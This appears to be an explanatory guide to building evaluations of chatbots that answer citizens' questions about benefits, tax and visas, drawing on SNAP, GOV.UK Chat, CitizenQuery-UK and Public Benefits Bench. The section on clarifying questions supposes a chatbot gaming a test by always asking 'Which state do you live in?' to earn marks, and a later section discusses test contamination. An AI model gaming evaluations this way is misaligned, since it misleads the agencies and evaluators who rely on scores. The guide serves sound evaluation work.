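# Building evaluations from real citizen questions about government services

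## What a test of civic answers consists of

Many people now ask a chatbot the questions about benefits, tax bills and visas that they once took to an advice bureau, a telephone line or a government website. A test of civic answers measures how well chatbots answer these questions. Someone collects questions, works out the right answer to each, puts the questions to one or more systems and scores the replies. The right answer can be hard to work out, as with a question that often comes up when somebody has lost a job but still has savings: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get food stamps?"

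"Food stamps" is the old name, still used in some states, for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries on a payment card. The federal government pays for the benefits and sets the basic rules. The states run the program and decide which applicants qualify, and some delegate the work to counties. An average of 42.4 million people a month received SNAP in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026).

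In most of the country, a person with $10,000 in savings can get SNAP if their income is low enough. Federal law limits savings to $3,000 for most households, but states can drop the limit through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, which makes a household eligible for SNAP because it qualifies for some other form of aid. By June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, 43 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and the US Virgin Islands used the option, and all but five of them had abolished their asset tests. California ignores the savings of most applicants, while Texas counts them. In Arkansas, $10,000 is too much, because the state allows $5,500 for twelve months and then applies the federal limits, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* (2026).

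Even within one state, the answer depends on the household and the kind of savings it has. For SNAP, a household usually means the people who live together and buy and cook their food together. A partner's savings therefore count, whoever's name is on the account. The federal asset limit is higher if a member is 60 or older or has a disability. Most pension savings do not count, and neither does a federal tax refund for twelve months after it is received. A household whose members all receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit, is exempt from the asset test.

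The correct answer also depends on the date. The asset limits come up for adjustment every October, and *SNAP* (2026), a memo from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to state agencies, raised the limit for households with an older or disabled member from $4,500 to $4,750 on 1 October 2026. The increase makes no difference to someone with $10,000, but it does to a 70-year-old with $4,600 in a state that applies the limit. USDA has also proposed restricting the option that lets states drop the limit, and it expects 6.3 million people to lose benefits because their income or assets exceed the usual limits, as NPR's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026) reported. The proposal was still open for comment in early December 2026. If it takes effect, the correct answer could change from "probably yes" to "no" for many people whose circumstances have not changed.

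### The parts of a test case

A test of civic answers is built from citizen queries, which are questions that members of the public ask about government rules, guidance or services that bear on their own circumstances. The term comes from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Open Data Institute in London. The most important part of the definition is the link to a person's own circumstances. Anyone can look up the answer to "What is the SNAP asset limit?", but the answer to "Can I get food stamps?" depends on the person asking. A chatbot that answers the second question with the federal asset limit states a true fact but misleads most of the people who would ask.

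A test case is one question together with its background facts, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The reference answer is the answer the test treats as right for a stated place, date and set of circumstances, and it should cite its official source. The date is called the as-of date, and without it no one can check the reference answer later. Here is an invented test case for the savings question.

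| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get food stamps? |
| Background facts | Aged 34, lives alone in Arkansas, no disability, has never received SNAP, earns $1,100 a month, keeps the money in an ordinary savings account |
| As-of date | 1 November 2026 |
| Reference answer | No, not while the savings are above $5,500, the Arkansas limit for the first twelve months |
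| Official source | Arkansas Department of Human Services, limits for October 2026 to September 2027 |
| Scoring rule | The answer must make clear that Arkansas limits savings and that $10,000 is over the limit; it must not suggest that every state has the same rule |

If the same person lived in a state without an asset test, their question would be worded the same, but the reference answer would change to "probably yes."

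Published tests fill in these parts very differently. The simplest is in *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a guide from Propel, which makes software for SNAP recipients. Its sample question is about the maximum monthly benefit for one person, and a few lines of code check whether the reply contains "$292". Propel offered this only as an illustration. The maximum rose to $298 in October 2025 and to $306 a year later, so the code would now fail a correct answer and pass an outdated one.

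Majithia and colleagues built a much larger dataset, CitizenQuery-UK. It holds 22,066 questions with answers, which a language model wrote from the text of GOV.UK, the British government's official website. Each entry has a persona with an age group, an education level, an income level and a home nation, plus an expected answer and a link to the source page. To score a chatbot's reply, a second model splits it into atomic claims, meaning single checkable statements, and compares each with the expected answer.

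Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a SNAP test from a company that evaluates AI models, gives the chatbot only some of the facts at first. One of its 459 questions might open with "Does a one-time work bonus affect SNAP eligibility in Indiana?" The chatbot learns the size of the bonus and how often the employer pays it only if it asks. A simulated client, a language model that plays the member of the public, answers the follow-up questions. The scoring rule is a list of rubric criteria, points that a good answer must make or avoid. SNAP policy experts validated the lists, which contain 2,931 criteria in all, or six to seven per question. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, decides which criteria a reply meets.

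### What is under test

The word "chatbot" covers three kinds of system, and a result for one of them does not carry over to the others.

A model answering from memory can use only what it learned in training. Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models this way. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, and it isolates the model's own contribution. Its obvious weakness is that the training data doesn't include later changes to the rules.

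A chatbot with web search can look up the rule through retrieval. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. The model writes its answer from those passages instead of relying on training alone.

Web search helped only a little in the SNAP test. When the chatbot had to answer without asking follow-up questions, search raised the average share of criteria met from 28.2% to 32.7%, and it lowered the score for two of the twelve models in Vals AI's published comparison. This is partly because web pages about SNAP asset limits contradict one another, as Propel points out, and many repeat the federal limit without mentioning the states that dropped it. Other rules are not online. The experts who reviewed the results found that models did badly where the answer depended on the procedures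 of a particular state, county or local office, such as how to reschedule a missed interview.

A government assistant also uses retrieval, but only from official pages. GOV.UK Chat, the assistant in the British government's GOV.UK app, answers from GOV.UK guidance and links to the pages it used. Its American counterpart, America.gov, opened in September 2026 and answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026).

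Restricting the sources keeps out old forum posts and carelessly written websites, but the answer can still be wrong. A single GOV.UK page may give one rule for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens, so an assistant can find the correct page and still apply the wrong rule. The government's guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), advises users to double-check answers because AI tools sometimes present false information confidently.

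According to the same guidance, GOV.UK Chat runs on the language model behind Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. Claude's score when answering from memory should not be treated as a score for GOV.UK Chat, because the official pages and the safeguards around the model also shape what the user sees. Anyone reporting a result has to state which system produced it, whether search was on, and which documents the system could reach.

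### Why complaints do not find the errors

These tests have become more pressing because the public already uses AI. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service's announcement of GOV.UK Chat, reports figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults in Britain now use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that three-quarters of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes. These figures cover every sort of use, so the share of people who ask about government services is smaller, by an unknown amount. Still, in the weeks before GOV.UK Chat's official launch on 14 May 2026, when it was available in the app without any publicity, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

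Waiting for complaints after release works poorly for a chatbot that answers civic questions, though a company could do this with most products. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone with $10,000 that they cannot get SNAP. That person will most likely not apply. If they had applied and the state had refused them, they would have received a notice and could have asked for a fair hearing within 90 days. The chatbot's answer produces no notice or case file, and the person has no reason to suspect a mistake. They may even rate the answer highly if it was clear and polite. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of such misinformation "likely invisible".

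A wrong "yes" is easier to notice than a wrong "no", because the person applies and the agency turns them down. So complaints will tend to undercount the errors that keep eligible people away. Usage logs are only a partial remedy. GOV.UK Chat asks people not to share personal information and filters out what they share anyway. That is sensible for privacy, but a reviewer reading the log may lack the facts that determine the right answer, whereas in a test case those facts are known from the start.

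### What a test is for

A test can inform several decisions. It is worth choosing one before collecting questions, because the decision determines which questions belong in the test and which score matters.

*Choosing a model.* A developer comparing models needs to ask them all the same questions, spread over the topics the product will handle. An average score is a reasonable summary of the results. The comparison should also include price. In the SNAP test, Claude Opus 4.8 met 68.1% of the criteria at $1.89 per test, and MiniMax-M3, an open model, met 64.1% at $0.25. Scores by topic are useful too. Propel suggests that if a cheap model handles income questions as well as an expensive one, a product can send those questions to the cheap one. Developers can also use the same test cases to compare prompts or sets of documents. Propel warns that adding all the federal regulations to a state's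 policy manual might produce more errors, which a developer could find out only by testing.

Before an agency releases an assistant to the public, it has to test the whole system on questions like those its users will send. The average matters less here than the worst answers. An answer is harmful if acting on it could cause someone to lose money, a right or legal status, or to miss a deadline. A service that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly may still be unfit for release if the remaining answer is harmful. Propel's guide similarly ties confidence in such a system to being able to identify failures and filter them out. The test should therefore include a higher proportion of risky cases than occurs in real use, and count them separately.

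Someone deciding whether to caution the public about chatbots should test the products people use, with questions in their own words, and report how often the answers mislead. Vals AI concluded from its June 2026 study that general-purpose AI was not yet a reliable source on SNAP, and advised states to steer residents towards trusted sources. The scores support caution, since no model in the study met 70% of the criteria. They are less useful for estimating what an ordinary user gets, because several of the best models require paid plans and Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 13 minutes on each question, longer than most people would wait. A missed criterion may also be a small omission rather than a wrong answer.

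Tracking change requires asking the same questions repeatedly. In August and September 2025, Propel, the company behind the guide, put the savings question to 44 models from the previous 18 months and published the results as *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. GPT-3.5 answered that $10,000 might make the person ineligible. Models from mid-2024 mentioned that some states had no limit, and GPT-5 explained that most states disregard savings. These answers show improvement on a single question, but not much about SNAP as a whole. The improvement has continued, with the top score on Public Benefits Bench rising from 68.1% in the June study to 76.9% by October.

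The answers to a test may need updating when its questions are reused. The best models in Propel's comparison named the 13 states that then still had an asset limit. Only 12 had one in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a model that gave the current list would lose marks against the 2025 answer key.

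## Collecting the questions people ask

Whether a chatbot's score on a test of civic questions shows how it would handle the public's questions depends on where the test's questions came from. Published tests use real, rewritten and generated questions, and their makers don't always say which. A real question is in the words of the member of the public who asked it, though personal details may have been removed. A rewritten question starts from a real person's situation, but a researcher or caseworker has rephrased it. A generated question is written by a language model, usually from an official web page.

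### Where to look

No organisation has a complete record of what people ask about government. Each source contains only questions asked through one channel, in wording that the channel encourages.

| Source | Who is missing | How the wording differs | Privacy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot logs | People who avoid chatbots or use a different one | Often short at first, with facts added in later messages | Remove personal details from the whole conversation, including the replies |
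| Helpline and caseworker records | People who could not get through or never sought help | Usually a staff member's summary, in official terms | Get the agency's permission, then strip out case details |
| Website search logs | People who browse, or who arrive from an outside search engine | A few keywords, seldom a full question | Remove names and reference numbers, and drop very rare searches |
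| Forum posts | People who would not discuss their affairs in public | Long stories addressed to other people | Paraphrase or ask permission, since a search engine can trace a quoted post to its writer |
| Public chat datasets | Everyone outside the group that agreed to share | Natural, but mixed with homework, fiction and office work | Check again for details that the publisher missed |
| Questions generated from official pages | The public as a whole | Tidy, and close to the vocabulary of the page | Very little, unless real posts served as models |

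The channel affects the topics as well as the wording. Majithia and colleagues describe two older studies. One, from 2000, covered 27 advice agencies in the UK and found questions about debt, unemployment, HIV/AIDS and, in Belfast, intimidation. The other, from 2011, looked at how people in Ontario searched municipal websites and found that they mostly wanted information about recreation and leisure. The studies also differ in country and level of government, so the channel can't explain the whole difference in topics. Still, a test built from the Ontario searches alone would reveal little about how well a system handles questions about debt.

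Public chat datasets are the easiest way for an outsider to see how people write to a chatbot. The best known is WildChat, a collection of conversations that people allowed researchers to publish in return for free use of ChatGPT. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,122 of them and found legal content in 1,367, of which 972 sought practical or personal guidance. The most common request was for advice on the person's rights and options, which appeared in 62.5% of the conversations classified by type, followed by explanations of the law at 36.6%. WildChat is useful for learning how people word their questions, but these figures don't show how often people ask ChatGPT about the law, because the researchers deliberately picked conversations that looked legal.

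People also leave out a great deal. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 queries that members of the public had typed into a legal-help tool running on GPT-4. The researchers read 200 of them to work out categories and then had software classify the full set. Only 30% of the queries contained any facts about the person's situation, and 71% were open-ended. A test in which every opening question arrives complete with age, income and place of residence is easier than the real task, even if its topics are well chosen. (How the missing facts should reach the chatbot is a separate problem.)

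For questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, the best sources are often records of things that have gone wrong. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) built its test from court cases about people who had sought legal help from someone who was not a lawyer. The situations are real and the consequences are on record. But a judge's account of what someone needed is unlikely to preserve their original wording, and people whose troubles never reached a court are missing. Appeals, complaints and overpayment files have the same strengths and weaknesses. They help identify dangerous questions but make them look more common than they are.

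Removing personal details can also remove what the question was about. When the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, published a post about its chatbot pilots, a reader commented about something their family had received for the children and asked, "How do I get a letter for this aid?" GDS staff took out the personal information, and the published comment no longer shows what the family received. Staff then had to ask which service the reader meant. Removing personal details will get harder as chatbots accept more than typing. America.gov takes PDF uploads and speech, according to Oberoi, so its records could include benefit letters and recorded voices.

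### Real questions: the GOV.UK Chat pilots

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which real users typed 26,508 questions. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions using a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks using a version inside the GOV.UK app.

Staff closely reviewed only a small part of the web questions. They scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs (about 4.5% of the web questions) by hand. They also went through the 2,135 questions asked by people who answered a survey, and studied 29 conversations in detail. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, half of all the questions asked. GDS uses both experts and automated tools to assess answers, and doesn't say how much of the app review was done by people.

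GDS also doesn't say how it chose the web conversations for scoring. A random sample of 1,084 pairs would give a fair picture of the whole pilot, but a batch that staff picked because something looked wrong would make the chatbot seem worse than it was.

The web users in the 2026 summary were probably people running or starting a business, rather than a cross-section of the public. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) said the link would appear on selected business pages, with a waiting list. *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, put the number of pages at 30, including "Set up a business". The UK government's press release *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses* gave a figure of up to 15,000 business users. The 2026 summary doesn't mention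 any of this, but the dates fit, and Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) refers to only one large pilot on the website before the one in the app.

The app pilot was narrower in a different way. The Government Digital Service's October 2025 *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice limits the feature to test users of the iPhone app who sign in with a government account and consent. This excludes Android users and, presumably, most people who find official websites difficult. A test made from the business pilot would probably have contained far less about driving and benefits, which were among the most common topics when more app users got access in 2026.

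Some messages people send to such a chatbot aren't citizen queries. During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate reply. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes software that sorts incoming messages by intent, with a label for greetings such as "Hi, how are you?" A test builder would drop the greetings and move the attempted tricks to a separate security test, but would keep questions the service can't answer, because a good assistant has to recognise them.

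The privacy filter also creates a gap in the logs. According to a record of how the chatbot works, published by DSIT, the government department that includes GDS, software checks each question for common formats such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Only accepted questions are stored, so people who paste in an entire letter, phone number included, will be underrepresented in the logs. A filter that looks for formats will also miss a sentence like "my son Callum has his tribunal in Leeds on Tuesday". According to the privacy notice, some personal data will get through, and GDS deletes conversations after 12 months. Anyone making a test from these logs would need to redact them again within that time.

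For the earliest trials by the Government Digital Service (GDS), content designers wrote both the sample questions and the ideal answers, according to GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). GDS added real questions later and made analysis of conversation logs central to its work on the chatbot. Its sets of questions with ideal answers remain internal, according to DSIT, so outside researchers can't test other systems on them.

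### Generated questions: CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues took the opposite approach. They gave the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages to Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They instructed the model to invent a persona, write a question that person would ask, answer it using only the page, and label the topic and type of question. Each persona has a profession and a level of digital skill, as well as traits such as age and income.

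The researchers report nine question-answer pairs per page. For 2,781 pages that would make 25,029, and they had 22,066 after removing faulty output. Anyone repeating the work will find a discrepancy, because the printed instructions ask for four pairs at a time and the researchers describe three runs per page, which would make twelve pairs per page rather than nine. *OpenGovCorpus* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version with about 7,500 pairs. It came from the same project, so it isn't an independent check on the later one.

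Questions written by a model tend to be grammatical and full of keywords. To counter this, the researchers studied how people ask for advice online, mainly on Reddit, and put examples in that style into the instructions. This helps with tone but also brings in forum habits. One example, about a death in the family, includes the question "For those who've been through it, what order did you do things in", which people would ask other people rather than a chatbot. The output the researchers print is plainer. One persona planning to take a driving test asks how to book the theory part and what information to provide, which is close to an official page heading rephrased as a question.

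The personas don't always fit their questions either. The researchers intended each question to suit its persona, so no minor, for instance, would ask about parenting. But in one of the three examples they print, a person under 18 asks the tax authority for help because she can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund. To check quality, three people read the same sample of 100 pairs twice, which is enough to catch common faults but leaves more than 99% of the dataset unread.

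A more important limitation is that the instructions leave out most of the questions that send people to an advice bureau. They require questions about "definite information only", forbid words such as "might" and "could", and require every answer to come from the page given to the model. A dataset made this way will have few questions that contain a mistaken belief, few that need two pages to answer, and none that GOV.UK fails to cover.

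Generated questions have advantages. CitizenQuery-UK covers all 16 topic areas on the GOV.UK home page, including some that a business pilot would barely touch. It contains no one's private details, so the researchers could publish most of it. The method also works for new rules that no one has had time to ask about. The researchers' software can make a similar dataset from any government website, given its address.

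When every page yields a fixed number of questions, the mix of topics depends on how the website is structured. A page with a million readers a year yields nine questions, the same as a page with a few hundred. If editors split one long guide into six pages, its topic gets 54 questions instead of nine, even though the public wants to know the same things. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that their topic counts follow the structure of GOV.UK, but say this is not sampling bias. That is fair if the aim is to measure how much of GOV.UK a model knows, but an estimate of how often the public gets a correct answer would be biased, possibly by a lot.

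### Rewritten questions: Public Benefits Bench

The 459 questions in the SNAP test fall somewhere between the other two. Vals AI calls them "generalized" scenarios that reflect problems SNAP clients often face, but it doesn't say where the source material came from. It describes its simulated client as playing "the original poster", a phrase from internet forums, which is weak evidence that the material came from forum posts. The safest description is that the questions are rewritten from situations of unstated origin.

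One sample question begins, "How long do remaining SNAP benefits stay on my EBT card" (the payment card that SNAP uses), then names the state and says that the person is no longer eligible. Someone whose case has just closed is more likely to ask whether "they" will take back what is left on the card. The rewritten question gives the chatbot the program, the type of card, the state and the person's eligibility status, which it would otherwise have to work out.

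Vals AI publishes unusually good information about coverage. It reports scores on a random subset of 230 questions, which its experts sorted by the person's stage in dealing with SNAP.

| Stage | Questions | Share of the 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a change | 70 | 30% |
| Using benefits | 42 | 18% |
| Renewal | 39 | 17% |
| Before applying | 34 | 15% |
| Application and interview | 25 | 11% |
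| Denial or termination | 14 | 6% |
| Overpayment and fraud | 6 | 3% |

A person with $10,000 in savings who wonders whether to apply is at a stage covered by 34 questions. Only nine of the 230 questions concern resources, the official term for savings and other assets. Six concern citizenship and immigration status, where Congress changed the rules in 2025, and Vals AI itself considers that topic underrepresented. California and New York supply more than their share of the full set, while many states have only a handful of questions. A model that had learned California's rules could therefore score well overall while misleading people in Texas.

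Vals AI weighted the question set towards common difficulties, which is reasonable for a test about public need. But it doesn't report how common each difficulty is, so no one can check or adjust the weighting. It also hasn't yet labelled the questions by what is at stake, though it plans to. For now, a wrong answer about office hours counts the same as a wrong answer about eligibility if the experts wrote the same number of criteria for each.

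### How the topic mix changes the score

The total score is a weighted average. It is the sum of each topic's share of correct answers multiplied by that topic's weight. The weights must sum to 100%. In the following example, with invented figures, two models answer questions on four topics.

| Topic | Share of pages | Share of public's questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
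| Business | 50% | 10% | 95% | 80% |
| Driving | 20% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Benefits | 20% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Visas | 10% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| **Total by pages** | | | **85.5%** | **82.5%** |
| **Total by demand** | | | **76.5%** | **84.0%** |

With page weights, model A's total is 47.5 + 18 + 14 + 6, or 85.5%. With demand weights, it is 9.5 + 27 + 28 + 12, or 76.5%. The answers are the same in both cases, but model A scores higher than the other model with page weights and clearly lower with demand weights, because it is strong on a topic that has many pages but that few people ask about. An agency that used page weights to choose between them would pick the model that does worse on the public's questions.

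Weights matter less when a model does about equally well on everything. In the June SNAP study, average scores for six of the seven stages were between 56% and 61%, while the seventh, overpayment and fraud, averaged only 41.5%. The overall average is roughly 58.5% if every question counts equally and 56.7% if every stage does, and the six questions on overpayment and fraud account for most of the difference. It therefore makes sense to look at the topic scores before spending months on better weights.

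Good demand weights are hard to get. Page views, call counts and chatbot logs each describe one channel, and the business pilot shows how misleading a single channel can be. When two sources disagree, the simplest remedy is to publish the total under both sets of weights. If the ranking stays the same under both, it is fairly safe to rely on.

### Realism, cost and fairness

A representative mix of questions is one part of a broader standard. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on public administration research to derive criteria that a test should meet if governments are to rely on it. The paper covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Some of its criteria, such as linking tasks into a whole process, matter less for a test of single answers, but three carry over well.

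Tests should be realistic in two ways. Each task should resemble real work, and the tasks together should occur in realistic proportions. A set of authentic questions is still unrealistic if some kinds of question appear too often or too rarely. Tests should also report cost, since an agency can't use a system it can't afford, and fairness, meaning how results compare between groups of people.

Rystrøm and colleagues then searched 1,304 papers for tests that met their criteria, and found that 518 presented tests of agents. Of those, 59.5% had realistic tasks, 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported any measure of fairness. Only one reported both cost and fairness, and none met all the criteria. A language model did most of the sorting. Among papers that the researchers also labelled by hand, it judged the tasks realistic in 63.6%, compared with 46.9% for the human readers. The true share of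 realistic tests is therefore probably lower than 59.5%, which strengthens their conclusion.

To test whether models answer different groups equally well, evaluators need to record who is asking when they collect the questions. Without those labels, they cannot later compare answers for older people, disabled people or people writing in a second language. Public Benefits Bench does not compare results between groups of claimants. CitizenQuery-UK has labels for age, education and income, but they describe invented people, so a comparison would show how models respond to Qwen's portrayal of, for example, a 70-year-old with little schooling. For real questions, the labels have to come from the people who asked, perhaps through an optional survey, which gives evaluators more personal data to protect.

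### Drawing the sample

The first step is to write down whose questions the test should represent. "Questions from adults in California who receive SNAP or are thinking of applying, asked in English or Spanish during 2026" is specific enough for someone to notice who is missing, while "SNAP questions" is too vague. The team can then compare that description with the available sources. If the logs contain hardly anyone over 70, the team can ask helpline staff to write down callers' questions word for word for two weeks, or can sit in an advice centre and listen. A dozen questions collected this way won't support a separate score for older people, but they can reveal problems that the logs miss.

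The next step is to group the duplicates and count them before removing any, because the count is the best available measure of how often people ask a question. Two questions are duplicates only if the same answer would be right for both, so "Can I get food stamps?" from someone in Texas isn't a duplicate of the same question from someone in California. Counting people as well as questions helps, because a few persistent people can make a topic look more popular than it is. In the GOV.UK pilots, web users asked an average of 2.4 questions each and app users 4.2.

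Cleaning is where tests most often lose what made the questions real. Take this invented message:

> hi its dawn in fresno, ex moved out in march n ive 4200 saved. i know u cant have over 3000 so do i have to spend it b4 i apply? mr hill at the office wouldnt say

Editors must remove Dawn's and Mr Hill's names. They can replace Fresno with another town in the same county, since counties run SNAP in California and local procedures differ. They can also change the date and the amount slightly, as long as an expert confirms that the answer stays the same. They should keep everything else, especially the belief that nobody may have more than $3,000. California ignores most applicants' savings, so Dawn may be about to spend hers unnecessarily, and a good answer would prevent that. Shortening the message to "What is the SNAP asset limit in California?" would remove the mistaken belief and any sign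 that she may spend her savings because of it.

Automatic filters can do similar damage. Majithia and colleagues used software to score each of their questions for bias. Of the ten with the highest scores, three were about discrimination at work, and the others mentioned age or named a country such as Ukraine or Jamaica. All ten were harmless requests for advice, and the researchers sensibly ignored the scores. Deleting every question above a threshold would have made the test look cleaner but removed questions from immigrants and people facing discrimination.

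Then sample by frequency and by stakes. A purely random sample has the right proportions, but it may contain only a few questions where an error would be serious. Suppose a cleaned log has 20,000 questions, of which experts class 1,000 as high-stakes, and there is enough money to test 300. A random draw would include about 15 high-stakes questions. Drawing 200 from the routine group and 100 from the high-stakes group gives a much better view of the dangerous ones. (Estimating how often harm occurs in real use takes further steps.)

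The test no longer has the same mix of questions as the log, so each question needs a weight. Each routine question in the test represents 95 in the log (19,000 divided by 200), and each high-stakes question represents ten. Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of the routine questions right and 70% of the high-stakes ones. The plain average over the 300 questions is 83.3%, and the weighted average is 89%. The weighted average estimates performance on the log, and the 70% should appear beside it. Later users of the test can't calculate the weighted average unless someone recorded the weights when the test was built.

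Each test case should also record its source, the date of collection and whether the question is real, rewritten or generated. A test set can mix all three, and generated questions can fill gaps that real ones leave, such as a new rule or a small state. Reporting scores separately for each type shows whether the chatbot does better on the tidy questions than on the messy ones, as it probably will.

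### Keeping some questions back

Once a test's questions and reference answers are on the internet, a company may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Researchers call this contamination, and it means the score partly measures whether the model has seen the test. Training on GOV.UK itself is fine, because models should know the official rules. A chatbot with web search might find the reference answers while looking up a rule, even if it was never trained on them.

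Evaluators usually protect a test by keeping part of it private. Majithia and colleagues published three sets of questions and held back a fourth. Vals AI uses its 230-question subset only for published results. It has put one complete sample conversation online, with the Missouri question about leftover benefits and the notes behind it, so that question should no longer count towards anyone's score.

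A hidden set works only if its questions don't overlap with those in the public set. Nine questions written from one page will overlap, so a model that has memorised six of them is more likely to answer the other three correctly. It is safer to keep all the questions from one page, or from one person's conversation, in the same set. The hidden and public sets should have the same mix of topics and difficulty. If they do, and both are large enough to rule out chance, a model that scores 90% on the public set and 78% on the hidden one has very likely seen the public questions.

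Outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are sensible or their answers correct. One compromise is to publish the topic counts and a few examples, and let an independent expert read the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Another is to release part of the hidden set each year and replace it with newly collected questions. This adds less work than it might seem, because rules change and the answers need regular updating anyway. Testing a commercial model means sending the hidden questions to the company that runs it, so the contract should forbid the company from training on them.

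## Supplying the facts a question leaves out

Someone who asks "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get food stamps?" hasn't said where they live, who they live with or what they earn. Seven in ten of the queries in *LLMs & Legal Aid* gave no facts about the person's situation. Anyone who builds a test from such questions has to decide whether and how the chatbot will get the missing facts. The examples below apply the four usual methods to the savings question, for the 34-year-old in Arkansas.

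| Method | What the chatbot receives | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | The question, plus "I'm 34, I live alone in Arkansas and I earn $1,100 a month" | "No", with the Arkansas limit of $5,500 |
| An answer for each case | The question alone | Most states ignore savings, some don't, and here is how to tell which yours is |
| A clarifying question | The question alone | "Which state do you live in?" |
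| A simulated client | The question, then replies to whatever the chatbot asks | "No", with the Arkansas limit, by the end of the conversation |

Putting the facts in the prompt takes little effort and leaves one right answer to check. It tests whether the chatbot knows the rule and can apply it. But the test builder has already picked out the facts that matter, as an intake interviewer would, so the score doesn't measure whether the chatbot would have noticed that one was missing.

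People can leave out a lot of what a model needs to know. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three models the full text of ten medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who played the patient and consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Missing facts explain only part of the gap, since people also ignored correct suggestions. The study tested models from 2024 on medical scenarios, so the size of the gap may differ for questions about benefits.

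Requiring the chatbot to answer for each case tests whether it knows which facts matter. The best replies in Propel's comparison did this by listing the states with an asset limit. The approach works when one or two facts decide the answer. Three yes-or-no facts make eight cases, and a reply that covers all eight correctly can score full marks while being very hard to use. Bean and colleagues found that people were poor at choosing among the possibilities a model offered. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants finally listed. Finding your own state in a list is much easier than that, but deciding whether you count as "categorically eligible" may not be.

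Rewarding a clarifying question measures whether the chatbot notices a missing fact, but not how it would use the reply. A chatbot can also game the test by always asking "Which state do you live in?", which earns marks even where the rule is the same everywhere. The test therefore needs some questions that are already complete, with a penalty for asking for more information. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) penalizes every turn of conversation in its test covering 82 New York City benefits. It divides the accuracy score by 1 plus a hundredth of the number of turns, so a chatbot that scores 60 after 20 turns ends up with 50. Long conversations can burden users. One older model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 81.7 turns per conversation and often hit the limit without reaching a decision.

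GOV.UK Chat now asks clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous. The Government Digital Service added them after its web pilot, where some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence and got no answer. The answer rate for in-scope questions is now 88%. The team gives no earlier figure and was improving other parts of the system over the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much the clarifying questions contributed. The answer rate also doesn't show whether people's replies led the chatbot to the right answer.

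A simulated client comes closest to real use, because the chatbot has to identify which facts are missing, ask for them and use the answers. However, the client is played by a second model, whose behavior can also affect the results.

### The four conditions of Public Benefits Bench

Vals AI measured the effect of adding a simulated client to its SNAP test. Each test case has a base query and a hidden context that the tested chatbot never sees directly. In the conversational runs, GPT-5.5 plays the client. It opens with the base query and answers follow-up questions from the hidden context. The judge model is Claude Opus 4.7, and its accuracy needs to be examined separately.

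Twelve models answered the 230 questions under four conditions: with web search, with conversation, with both, and with neither. Without conversation, each model could reply only once and could not ask questions.

Vals AI has archived the first version of the results, dated 9 June 2026, and replaced it with version 1.1, which gives the same date for its four-condition study. The 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from version 1.1. In the archived version, that model scored 62.1%, and Claude Fable 5 led with 71.7%.

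| Condition | June version, all 13 models | June version, 12 shared models | Version 1.1, same 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 42.9% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Web search | 49.5% | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 50.0% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Both | 56.3% | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Vals AI reported that the gain from conversation rose from 7.6 points in the June version to 24.5 points in version 1.1, while the gain from search fell from 6.9 points to 4.5.

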